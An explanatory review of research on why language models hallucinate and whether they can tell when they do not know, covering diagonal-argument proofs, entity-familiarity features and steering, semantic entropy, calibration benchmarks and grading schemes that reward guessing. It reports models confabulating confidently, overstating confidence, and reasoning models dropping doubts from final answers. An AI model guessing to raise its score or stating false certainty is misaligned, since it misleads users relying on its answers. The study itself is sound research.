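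Hu and colleagues paired similar scientists, described a person who could be either of them, and added a fact that ruled one out. Eight model configurations had error rates from 2.5% to 37% on 2,925 such questions. The researchers also asked about the deciding facts separately. Claude Sonnet 4.6, on its low reasoning setting, answered both separate questions correctly for 76% of the pairs, but still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those cases. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, six of the eight configurations made no errors and the worst had an error rate of 3.4%.

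This shows that a model can learn the facts and still fail to use them. It is less certain that frequency is the cause, because Hu and colleagues could not measure how often the associations appeared in training. Their data rule out the simplest frequency explanation, that models choose the more famous name, since every configuration made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. Hu and colleagues instead suspect specific associations, such as the link between a person and an award.

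### Is hallucination inevitable?

Some researchers argue that no language model could ever be free of hallucination. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, treat a model as any computer program that gives an output for every input, and count every output that differs from the single correct one as a hallucination. Their proof uses a *diagonal argument*, a method that the mathematician Georg Cantor devised to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. List all the models, list all the questions, and write down each model's answers:

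| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 2 | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model 3 | no | no | **no** |
| Correct answer | no | no | yes |

The last row reverses each answer on the diagonal, so every model gets at least one question wrong. The lists can be infinitely long and can include every stage of every model's training. If more than two answers are possible, one can also make each model fail on infinitely many questions by choosing, for each question, a correct answer that none of the models listed so far has given.

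In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) conclude from such results that hallucination is an intrinsic property of language models which no size or design can overcome. But the theorem proves only that for any list of models, there is some possible set of correct answers on which they all fail. It does not show that the real answers to people's questions are like this. Some real problems cannot be solved by any program, such as determining whether any given program will eventually stop. A finite set of facts, however, such as the known genetic causes of all rare diseases, poses no such obstacle, because a lookup table can hold it.

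A model can also avoid errors by declining to answer. OpenAI's preprint describes a system that would never hallucinate because it answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, but argue that a useful model must eventually answer some question that was not in its training data. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a hallucination. In Xu and colleagues' formal setting, only one reply to each question is correct, so "I don't know" usually counts as a hallucination. They also say that their theorem about individual models does not apply to systems that receive outside knowledge, such as a database.

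Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem but deny that it matters in practice, because infinitely many errors can still be extremely rare. Suppose a program picks the number 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8, and so on. Infinitely many numbers are greater than 20, but the chance of picking one of them is about one in a million. Similarly, a model could fail on infinitely many questions that almost nobody asks. Suzuki and colleagues prove that with enough correct training data, a learner can make the probability of hallucination as small as one likes, whatever the correct answers are.

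The learner in Suzuki and colleagues' proof simply memorises questions and answers, and needs to have seen nearly every question up to a certain length. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible strings of 20 characters. They acknowledge that the method is only a tool for the proof. Their argument refutes the claim that the diagonal argument explains the errors people actually see. But it offers little hope for rare facts, because it assumes training data that cover almost everything anyone will ask.

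Another line of theory studies what a model gives up by avoiding errors. In *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), Kleinberg and Mullainathan consider an algorithm that receives examples from an unknown "language", meaning a set of valid texts, and must produce new ones. They show that it can eventually produce only valid texts, even though it may never identify the language exactly. Their algorithm does this by repeatedly narrowing the range of what it produces. If the language were the set of all true statements, the algorithm might end up repeating variations on a few safe ones. Researchers call this a trade-off between *validity* and *breadth*. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) examines how hard it is to have both, and notes that avoiding hallucination is easy if a model may limit its output.

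Later work shows that algorithms need not give up so much breadth. In *Density Measures for Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2025) measure breadth by *density*, roughly the share of the valid texts that an algorithm eventually produces. Among the whole numbers, for example, even numbers have a density of one half, while square numbers have a density of zero even though there are infinitely many of them. Earlier algorithms could end up with zero density, but Kleinberg and Wei found one whose density is always above zero. Researchers are still studying how much breadth is possible for a given collection of languages, as *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) explains. A model that answers questions needs less breadth than these theories require, since one valid reply per question is enough. For such a model, giving up breadth mostly means saying "I don't know"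 more often, which is useful only if it does so on the questions it would otherwise get wrong.

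## Can a model tell that it does not know?

A model can decline the right questions only if something in it differs between those it can answer and those it can't. Researchers have looked for this difference inside the network, in how much the answers vary when they repeat a question, and in the model's stated confidence. All three help identify wrong answers, but none is reliable when a model gives the same wrong answer every time.

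### Features and steering

A network processes text in a series of layers. After each layer, it has a list of numbers for each token, and this list is called the token's *hidden state*. In Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model with 28 layers, each list has 2,048 numbers. Researchers can often link a concept to a *direction*, meaning a pattern of increases and decreases across the list. A *feature* is a direction that is active when the text involves a certain concept, such as basketball or an unfamiliar name.

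One common way to find features is to train a *sparse autoencoder*. This is a second, simpler network that learns to rebuild each hidden state x from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few of them at a time:

x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction from the dictionary, each a is the activity of the feature with that direction, and b is a constant. Nearly all the a's are zero. One dictionary for Qwen3-1.7B has 32,768 directions, of which 50 are active in any one state. Researchers work out what a feature stands for by reading the passages in which it is most active.

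A feature may accompany a behaviour without causing it, so researchers test for causation by *steering*. They add a multiple of the feature's direction d to the hidden state x while the model runs (x + αd) and see how the output changes. A negative α suppresses the feature.

### The known-entity circuit

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic used features to trace what makes Claude 3.5 Haiku answer a question or decline it. They asked the model, in its usual role as an assistant, which sport Michael Batkin plays. The name was unfamiliar to the model, and it apologised and declined to answer. When they instead gave it a plain sentence to continue, without the chat format, it wrote that Batkin plays pickleball.

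The apology came from a group of "can't answer" features. Features that are active in any conversation between a user and an assistant switch this group on, so the model declines by default. Features for unfamiliar names increase the group's activity. If the question is about Michael Jordan instead, features for known people and known answers suppress the group, and the model replies "basketball".

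Steering experiments support this account. When the researchers boosted the known-answer features on the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed the same features on the question about Jordan, the model sometimes expressed uncertainty instead of answering.

The circuit also helps explain a confabulation that occurred without steering. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. The known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and the model declined to answer when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough. It also declined to name a paper by a less famous researcher, without any intervention.

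The known-answer features thus seem to respond largely to whether a name is familiar, which is only a rough guide to whether the model has stored the requested fact. Models should be most likely to confabulate when someone asks for an obscure detail about a familiar subject. For example, the word "alkaptonuria" appears many times in a model's training data, so a question about a minor clinical trial for the disease might switch off the default even if the model has stored nothing about that trial. Familiarity may also be why models decline questions about invented items more often than questions about obscure real ones.

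The researchers conclude that they found only part of the mechanism. Boosting the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model decline to answer the question about Jordan, and the interventions that did work had to be very strong compared with the features' normal activity.

### Matching features in Gemma

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They compared many entities statistically instead of tracing individual prompts. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and asked the model for several facts about each one. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They then looked for features active on most known entities and few unknown ones, or the reverse.

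The best features worked for all four kinds of entity. In Gemma 2 2B, the clearest ones appeared from around the ninth of 26 layers. One is active on real titles such as "Yellow Submarine" and "12 Angry Men", and its counterpart is active on invented ones such as "Turquoise Submarine" and "20 Angry Men".

Ferrando and colleagues then asked the chat version of the model 100 questions about unknown entities. When they boosted the unknown-entity feature, the model declined to answer nearly all of them. When they altered the model's weights so that no part of the network could write in that feature's direction, it declined far fewer than usual. Boosting the known-entity feature made it decline only slightly less often, but in one example the model invented details about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent basketball player. The effects were weaker in two larger models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

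The features may also affect recall. When a model answers a question about a person, components called attention heads copy stored facts from the person's name to the place where the answer begins. Boosting the unknown-entity feature made these heads attend less to the name, even for people the model had stored facts about.

The features that Ferrando and colleagues found in the pretrained model also controlled when the chat model declined to answer. This suggests that pretraining already produces features for familiar and unfamiliar names, and that post-training connects them to abstention. A small independent experiment, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, fits this explanation. Without steering, the pretrained model did not decline to complete the sentence about Michael Batkin, and its most likely guess for his sport was golf. Adding the features specific to Michael Jordan,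 at twice their normal strength, raised the probability of "basketball" from 3.4% to 12.5% and made it the top guess.

Two other results from that experiment call for caution. Removing all 4,697 Jordan-specific features from the sentence about Jordan cut the probability of "basketball" from 73% to 42%, but removing the same number of random features lowered it about as much. When the prompt was in Arabic, the model's top guess for the Eiffel Tower's city was Dubai, and boosting the tower's features also made Dubai a more likely answer for an invented tower. A name can therefore be familiar to a model even when the fact stored with it is false.

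### Predicting and steering abstention

A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to predict something from a model's hidden state, such as whether the model is about to decline a question. A probe can be accurate merely because it detects a surface feature of the question. For example, if a model declines only questions that mention a recent year, the probe just needs to detect the year, and a program that reads the question without access to the model could do equally well.

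*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) controls for this with ConfabQA, a set of 784 questions. Of these, 143 are about well-known facts from before the models' training cutoff, 153 are about obscure facts from before it, and 488 are about later events. One of the questions about obscure facts is who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony. The answer is Rod Steiger, but Qwen3-1.7B confidently named another actor.

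Qwen3-1.7B answered 235 questions correctly, got 402 wrong and declined 147, all of them about events after the cutoff. It declined none of the obscure older questions, though it got two thirds of them wrong. Whether it declines therefore seems to depend on signs that a question is about recent events, and hardly at all on whether it has the answer.

The probe used the hidden state just before the first token of the reply to predict whether the model would abstain or answer wrongly. Kazei compared it with the best of four classifiers that used only the question's wording, subject area and expected difficulty. The probe was 7.4 percentage points more accurate for Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 points more accurate for Gemma 2 2B. For Llama 3.2 3B the gain was 2.2 points, which is small enough to be noise. So in at least two of the three models, the hidden state contains information beyond what the question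 alone provides about whether the model will abstain.

Predicting whether an answer will be *correct* was harder. For Qwen3-1.7B, the hidden state added no more than about 3 points on ConfabQA. On PopQA, another set of factual questions, it added 4.4 points for Qwen but 24.9 for Llama. Model size does not explain the difference, since a Qwen model with more than twice as many parameters gained only 5.8 points. Kazei suspects the cause is a stage in Llama 3's post-training that trained the model to decline questions it had been answering confidently and wrongly.

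Kazei also steered Qwen3-1.7B by pushing the hidden state once, just before the first token, along the direction the probe had found. The table shows the results for 30 replies of each kind, with the size of each push given relative to the average size of the hidden state.

| Reply without steering | Result measured | Pushed away from declining (1.2×) | No push | Pushed towards declining (0.9×) |
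|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | Opens like an abstention | 0% | 10% | 97% |
| Wrong answer | Actually declines | 10% | 0% | 30% |
| Abstention | Actually declines | 17% | 100% | 100% |
| Abstention | Gives a wrong answer | 77% | 0% | 0% |
| Correct answer | Still gives the correct answer | 93% | 100% | 57% |

After the model's hidden state was pushed towards declining, 97% of the formerly wrong replies opened like an abstention, typically with "As", the first word of "As of my knowledge cutoff". But only 30% of them went on to decline, while the rest hedged and then gave an answer. Doubling the push raised the share of abstention-like openings to 100%, but the share that declined stayed at 30%. Kazei got about the same share of abstentions by putting the opening words into the reply without changing the hidden state.

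These results suggest that the direction controls how a reply begins and has little to do with whether the model has the fact. Pushing the model away from declining mostly produced confabulations, so it had not been declining questions it could answer correctly. Pushing it towards declining left more than half of its correct answers intact. A reply can therefore sound cautious and still contain a confabulation.

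In Gemma 2 2B, Kazei turned 87% of wrong answers into full abstentions, but only with pushes many times larger than the hidden state. Pushes no larger than the hidden state turned 30–40% of wrong answers into full abstentions, compared with 3–20% for pushes in random directions.

Models also differ in what they do by default. In Qwen3-1.7B, Kazei found features that predict an abstention but none that predict a confabulation, so the model seems to attempt an answer by default. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the Anthropic researchers found that the default is to decline. Llama 3.2 3B behaves more like Haiku. When it did not correctly answer a question about later events, it declined 97.5% of the time. The default probably depends on how developers post-train a model.

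### Do these signals carry over to other models and questions?

Researchers often compare signals using a score called *AUROC*. For a signal that should be higher for correct answers, this is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher value than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect signal scores 1 and a useless one 0.5. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature in an earlier Gemma chat model that predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. The feature is also active when the model reads news reports that say a cause is unknown or a person's condition is undisclosed.

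Vicentino, in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, looked for the known-entity features in Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger model that writes out its reasoning. The best feature distinguished known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.81. An ordinary probe scored 0.89, but the difference was not statistically clear. Steering with that feature did not make the model better at deciding when to decline. Removing 200 features at once had a large effect, far greater than removing 200 random ones, but a check of the answers showed that the model was confabulating more. Its wrong answers about known entities rose from 62% to 77%, and its correct ones fell from 8% to zero.

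Signals can also fail on new kinds of question within one model. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) searched Gemma 2 for features that indicate whether a question can be answered. On the reading-comprehension questions used for the search, the best features were right about 80% of the time and probes about 90%. Both also did well on equations with a missing variable. But the features did badly on yes-or-no questions, and the probe did badly on questions about the ages of famous and unknown people. The autoencoder contained good features for these other questions, but the usual method of choosing features missed them.

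A probe that works on trivia may therefore fail on medical questions, and its developers might not notice unless they also test it on medical questions. These experiments also do not show whether the largest models of 2026 have the same circuits.

### Comparing repeated answers

Most people who use a chatbot cannot see its hidden states, but they can ask it the same question again. Farquhar and colleagues turned this into a measure called *semantic entropy*, which is high when a model's answers differ in meaning. It takes three steps:

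1. Ask the model the same question ten times, at a temperature high enough for the answers to vary.
2. Group the answers by meaning. A language model compares them in pairs, and two answers go in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. "Paris" and "It's Paris" would go together.
3. Compute the entropy, −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of the answers in each group.

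Suppose a model is asked ten times to name the gene behind an obscure disease, and four answers name one gene, three name a second and three name a third. The entropy of the answers is −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.3 ln 0.3), or about 1.09 nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms). It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and ln 10, or about 2.3, if they all differed. A program can decline to answer, or warn the user, whenever the entropy is above some threshold.

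This version only counts answers, so it works with any chatbot. Another version also uses token probabilities and performs about equally well.

Semantic entropy works because it groups answers by meaning. A model can phrase one correct answer in ten ways, and entropy computed from the wording alone would count this variation as uncertainty. Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models from 2023 on five sets of questions. Semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for both wording-based entropy and a simple probe. The probe did even worse on questions unlike those it was trained on, whereas semantic entropy needs no training.

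The method can group answers incorrectly. Llama 2 answered a question about the launch of a television service with "1998" in some samples and "1 October 1998" in others. The method put the two in different groups and flagged a correct answer as a confabulation. *HACK* (2025) found that temperature also matters, with more hallucinations looking certain at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1.

To check longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write 21 short biographies and split them into 150 claims. For each claim, a program wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. This method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true, but it required running the model many more times for every paragraph.

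### Asking the model how sure it is

A method that needs less computation is to show the model its own answer, ask whether the answer is true or false, and measure the probability the model assigns to "true". In tests by Farquhar and colleagues, this method had an AUROC of 0.70, but it seemed to improve with model size.

An even simpler method is to ask the model how confident it is, as a percentage, but small models are bad at this. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with three to nine billion parameters state close to the maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. When Ferrando and colleagues named an entity that Gemma 2 2B did not know and asked whether it was sure it knew it, the model leaned towards "yes".

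A model's hidden state often contains better information about whether an answer is right than its stated confidence does. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found one direction in the hidden state that gives a well-calibrated estimate of how likely an answer is to be right, and another that controls the confidence the model states. The two directions are almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 (1 means the same direction and 0 means no overlap). Steering the second to match the estimate from the first made the stated confidence much better calibrated.

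Larger models do better but still tend to be overconfident. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and were underconfident on easy ones, as people are.

One test asked for a person's age at death, given only their sex and an age they had reached. The models also had to state the chance that their guess was within a certain number of years of the correct age. Michael and colleagues could calculate the true chance from official life tables. When the guess had to be within one year, the models stated a 34% chance on average, but the true chance was about 10%. Across the whole test, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 4 percentage points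 for models that write out their reasoning and 15 points for the others.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 newer models on 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Some were almost impossible to know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. The measure was the *Brier score*, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. A model that guesses at random and always states 25% confidence would score 0.1875.

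Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a volunteer with internet access and one minute per question, who scored 0.105. GPT-5 scored 0.141 with little reasoning and about 0.12 with more. Five models did worse than the random guesser, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

The Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration. A model that was 50% sure of every answer and right half the time would be perfectly calibrated, yet it would score 0.25, worse than the random guesser's 0.1875. A score between those two values doesn't prove bad calibration. But a calibrated model's expected score is never above 0.25, and Flash-Lite's score was, so its confidence was misleading. ffrench-Constant and colleagues also stress that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. This is weak evidence that accuracy and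 calibration are separate abilities, because its score and that of Claude Opus 4.6 are the same to three decimal places.

A model's confidence estimates can help rank questions by how likely it is to answer them correctly, even when the percentages themselves are wrong. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra attempted 87 open conjectures in geometry and estimated its chance of solving each. It was highly overconfident, but more often than not it gave higher chances to the problems it went on to solve than to the others. Users of such a model can't take "90% sure" literally, but they have good reason to check its least confident answers first.

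### When a model is consistently wrong

Semantic entropy measures whether a model's answers agree, so it cannot detect a false answer that the model gives consistently. If a model names the gene HPD every time it is asked what causes alkaptonuria, the entropy is 0, just as it would be if the model always named the correct gene, HGD. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not cover such errors.

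*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls an error *self-consistent* if the model's most likely answer is wrong and 15 further samples all have the same meaning. In two families of open models, with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors as smaller models, or slightly more. Repeating the question therefore reveals a smaller share of the larger models' errors.

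They then tested several detection methods on four models and two sets of questions. The table gives the range of AUROC scores.

| Method | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Self-questioning | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe of the model's hidden state | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same probe, plus one of a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

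Semantic entropy did worse almost by definition, because Tan and colleagues selected errors on which every sample agreed. Its score can even fall below 0.5, since correct answers sometimes vary a little between samples and these errors do not. Self-questioning and probes also did worse, which is more informative. Probes still detected many self-consistent errors, but their scores in the table are for questions from the same set they were trained on, and they usually did worse on the other set.

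Some confident errors concern facts that the model knows. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, selected questions that a model reliably answered correctly, then put a short text before each one, such as a child's request for help with a school project. The model then got some of them wrong. Even with the certainty threshold that best separated these wrong answers from correct ones, 10–40% of the wrong answers were above it.

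Post-training made this worse. In the pretrained version of Mistral 7B, about 20% of these wrong answers began with a token that the model gave a probability of at least 0.5. In the version trained to follow instructions, about 20% began with a token that had a probability of at least 0.9. A probability threshold that works for a pretrained model may therefore let through many more errors after the model is trained to follow instructions.

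A second model can help because different models tend to make different self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B shared only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues therefore gave the first model's answer to a second model and trained a probe on the second model's hidden state. Combining this probe with one trained on the first model's hidden state improved the detection of self-consistent errors in every test. In a smaller comparison, a larger second model from a different family helped most. However, models that learned from much of the same text may share a popular misconception, and the second model would then be as confident in the wrong answer as the first.

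## Why do models still guess after further training, and can they be taught to decline?

A model's hidden state and the variation in its answers when it is asked the same question repeatedly help to identify answers that are likely to be wrong. Post-training could therefore teach a model to decline in those cases, and to some extent it does. Kalai and colleagues argue that the way developers grade their models keeps it from doing more.

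### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for any other reply, including "I don't know". A model that has no idea when someone's birthday is has a 1-in-365 chance of a point if it guesses 10 September, and no chance if it declines. Kalai and colleagues prove that declining is never the best reply under such grading, whatever a test-taker believes about the correct answer, because at least one answer has some chance of being right.

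In a hypothetical example from OpenAI's preprint, one model declines when it is unsure, and an otherwise identical model guesses. The model that guesses scores higher. Developers use such scores to choose training data, training methods and which version to release, so they can unintentionally select for guessing.

OpenAI gives the example of two of its small 2025 models, tested on SimpleQA's short factual questions. The last three rows of the table show OpenAI's figures rescored in points per 100 questions.

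| | GPT-5-mini (with reasoning) | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Declined | 52% | 1% |
| Score with no penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Score with 1 point off per error | −4 | −51 |
| Score with 3 points off per error | −56 | −201 |

On accuracy alone, the older o4-mini scores two points higher, but it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. If each error is penalized by more than about 0.04 points, o4-mini scores lower, because its 49 extra errors lose more points than its two extra correct answers gain. With a penalty of one point per error, both models score below 0, which is what a model would score by declining every question.

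The size of the penalty determines how sure a model should be before it answers. Suppose an answer has a probability p of being right, and each error costs L points. The expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p)L

and the score for declining is 0. Answering is therefore worthwhile only if p is greater than

t = L/(1 + L)

The confidence threshold t is 50% when the penalty L is 1, 75% when L is 3 and 90% when L is 9. A model with 60% confidence should answer when L is 1, since its expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points. It should decline when L is 3, since its expected score is 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 points. Plain accuracy is the case L = 0, where the threshold is zero and any guess is worth making.

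A test can create the same incentive without a penalty by giving t points for declining. For example, three quarters of a point for declining can replace a penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer. C. K. Chow published a version of the rule in 1970, and some school exams have long taken off marks for wrong answers. No single penalty suits every question, because some errors do more harm than others. Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for a lift.

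### How popular benchmarks treat "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks to find out how common right-or-wrong grading is. They took eight from two leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, and added SWE-bench (programming) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions). Nine of the ten give essentially no credit for admitting ignorance.

The exception is WildBench, which has language models grade replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Even there, a reply that doesn't help the user may get 3 or 4 points, while a fair reply with some factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. Humanity's Last Exam also reports each model's calibration, but its main score is accuracy.

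Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and HELM's larger collection includes tests on which "I don't know" is sometimes the correct answer. But developers publish scores on these ten, among others, when they release a model. One more specialised hallucination test would do little to offset them, so Kalai and colleagues want to change the main benchmarks instead.

### Telling the model how it will be graded

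They propose the *open rubric*, a question that comes with its own scoring rule. For example, the prompt might say that a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses one, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. Asking the same questions with different penalties can then test whether a model guesses when errors carry no penalty and holds back when the penalty is high.

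Kalai and colleagues tried this on four leading models of early 2026, using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions and penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. They also gave each model a simple safeguard against hallucination. The model answers each question twice, independently, and then judges whether the answers agree. If they do, the program returns the first answer. Otherwise, it returns "I don't know". The researchers wanted to know whether a developer who looked only at the scores would adopt this safeguard.

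In the table, each cell gives the average score per question without the safeguard and then with it.

| Model | Rule not stated, no penalty | Rule not stated, penalty 1 | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
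| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The safeguard makes every model look worse on ordinary accuracy, shown in the first column. When the rule is stated, the safeguard helps every model at every penalty, including 3 and 9.

The table also shows that much of the safeguard's advantage comes from the penalty for errors, since the safeguard still scores better in the second column, where the models aren't told about the penalty. The small gains in the third column have a different cause, because declining is pointless when errors aren't penalised. For that case, the researchers changed the safeguard so that the model picked the better of its two answers. Stating the rule mainly lets one model do well under every scoring scheme, because the rule indicates which behaviour is wanted.

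When Kalai and colleagues reran GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA without stating a scoring rule, it declined 63% of the questions and got 16% right, against 21% for o4-mini. Once told that only correct answers counted, it declined fewer than 2% and got 22% right, ahead of o4-mini's 20%. Without the rule, 43% of the answers it gave had been correct. With the rule, it attempted about 62 more questions per 100 but got only about six more right, so most of the questions it had declined were ones it would have got wrong.

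### Is grading the whole explanation?

OpenAI itself says that evaluation methods are only part of the reason hallucinations persist, and the open-rubric experiment supports this. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models were told the penalty for an error, but without the safeguard they still scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question. A fair scoring rule doesn't help much if a model assigns 90% confidence to answers that are right far less often.

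Kalai and colleagues also concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so good behaviour under an open rubric may not carry over to ordinary conversation. The experiment trained no models, so it shows which version a scoreboard would rank higher, but not how much scoreboards have shaped the models people use. Experiments on post-training give more direct evidence, and they point to some causes unrelated to leaderboards.

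### Training on facts the model does not have

*Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. If an example contains a fact that the model never stored, training pushes the model to give an answer it has no basis for. Several researchers suspected that this teaches models to make things up in general.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this on PaLM 2-S, a Google model. They asked it each question many times, with different worked examples in the prompt, and called a fact unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on training sets of equal size but with different shares of unknown facts, and tested the copies on other questions.

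The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. The unknown facts did almost no harm if training stopped when performance on separate questions peaked, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the examples, but they did a lot of harm after 50 passes. A copy trained only on unknown facts got 37.5% of the test questions right at the early stopping point and 25.8% after 50 passes. On questions that the original model had always answered correctly, the copy's accuracy fell from 96% to 56%.

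Two years later, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues reproduced the effect in newer open models and looked for its cause (*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, 2026). When they trained a small Qwen model on equal numbers of known and unknown facts, its accuracy on other facts it had known fell by about 15 percentage points. Accuracy did not fall when they trained it on known facts alone.

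New facts seem to damage what a model already knows mainly through interference, in which they disturb stored facts about similar things. Kaplan and colleagues trained a model on invented facts about two kinds of subject. Some had plausible names, such as Bergadena, a fictional city in Greece, and others had random codes for names. Facts about the plausible names did more damage as their number grew, and the model began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Facts about the codes did almost no damage, even when there were a million of them. If the model had picked up a general habit of guessing, both kinds of facts should have done similar damage.

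This explanation also suggests a fix, called *self-distillation*. The researchers first train the model briefly on known facts and freeze a copy. They then continue training on both known and new facts, penalising the model for drifting from the copy's probabilities. This cut the loss of old facts from about 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts. Updating only the attention layers also preserved the old facts, but the model learned just 1% of the new ones, so this method suits developers who want to change a model's style without adding knowledge.

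In a more realistic test with 15,000 general instructions, performance fell 7.4 points from its peak with ordinary fine-tuning and 1.7 points with self-distillation. Careless fine-tuning can thus enlarge the gaps in a model's knowledge, but it doesn't explain why the model answers questions about things it never knew.

### Does training in reasoning make models guess more?

Developers train reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, largely by *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The model attempts a maths or programming problem several times, a program marks each attempt right or wrong, and training makes the kinds of attempt marked right more likely. The program never marks "I don't know" as right, so this training doesn't reinforce declining to answer.

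*AbstentionBench*, from researchers at Meta, measured the effect in 2025 on more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright. One asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, but leaves out the dog's weight. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary assistants they were built from, and often made up the missing information.

Researchers tested the versions of Tülu 3, an open model, that its developers released after each stage of post-training. The first two stages, which used example replies and people's preferences, made the model abstain more often on most kinds of question. The last stage, which rewarded answers that could be verified as correct, made it abstain less. In the reasoning models they tested, the written reasoning often contained doubts that were missing from the final answer.

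In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four small open models on competition mathematics, rewarding only correct answers. Afterwards, none declined more than 8% of a set of unanswerable word problems, although every training prompt had included an invitation to say "I don't know".

Other studies from the same months seemed to find the opposite. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that reasoning models were better calibrated than ordinary ones, and that ordinary models also improved when prompted to think slowly. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) found that the answer depended on how the models were trained. Models that learned first from worked examples and then from verifiable rewards generally hallucinated less on factual questions, while models that had only one of these stages tended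 to hallucinate more.

These findings can be reconciled, because stating a sensible confidence and declining to answer are different behaviours. A model may state 30% confidence and still give its best guess, especially if training has only rewarded answers. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) shows that longer reasoning had much more effect on whether models answered than on their knowledge. With more reasoning, Grok-3 mini hallucinated on fewer SimpleQA questions, but in 93% of the cases that improved, it had declined to answer. In gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new hallucinations were on questions it had declined with less reasoning.

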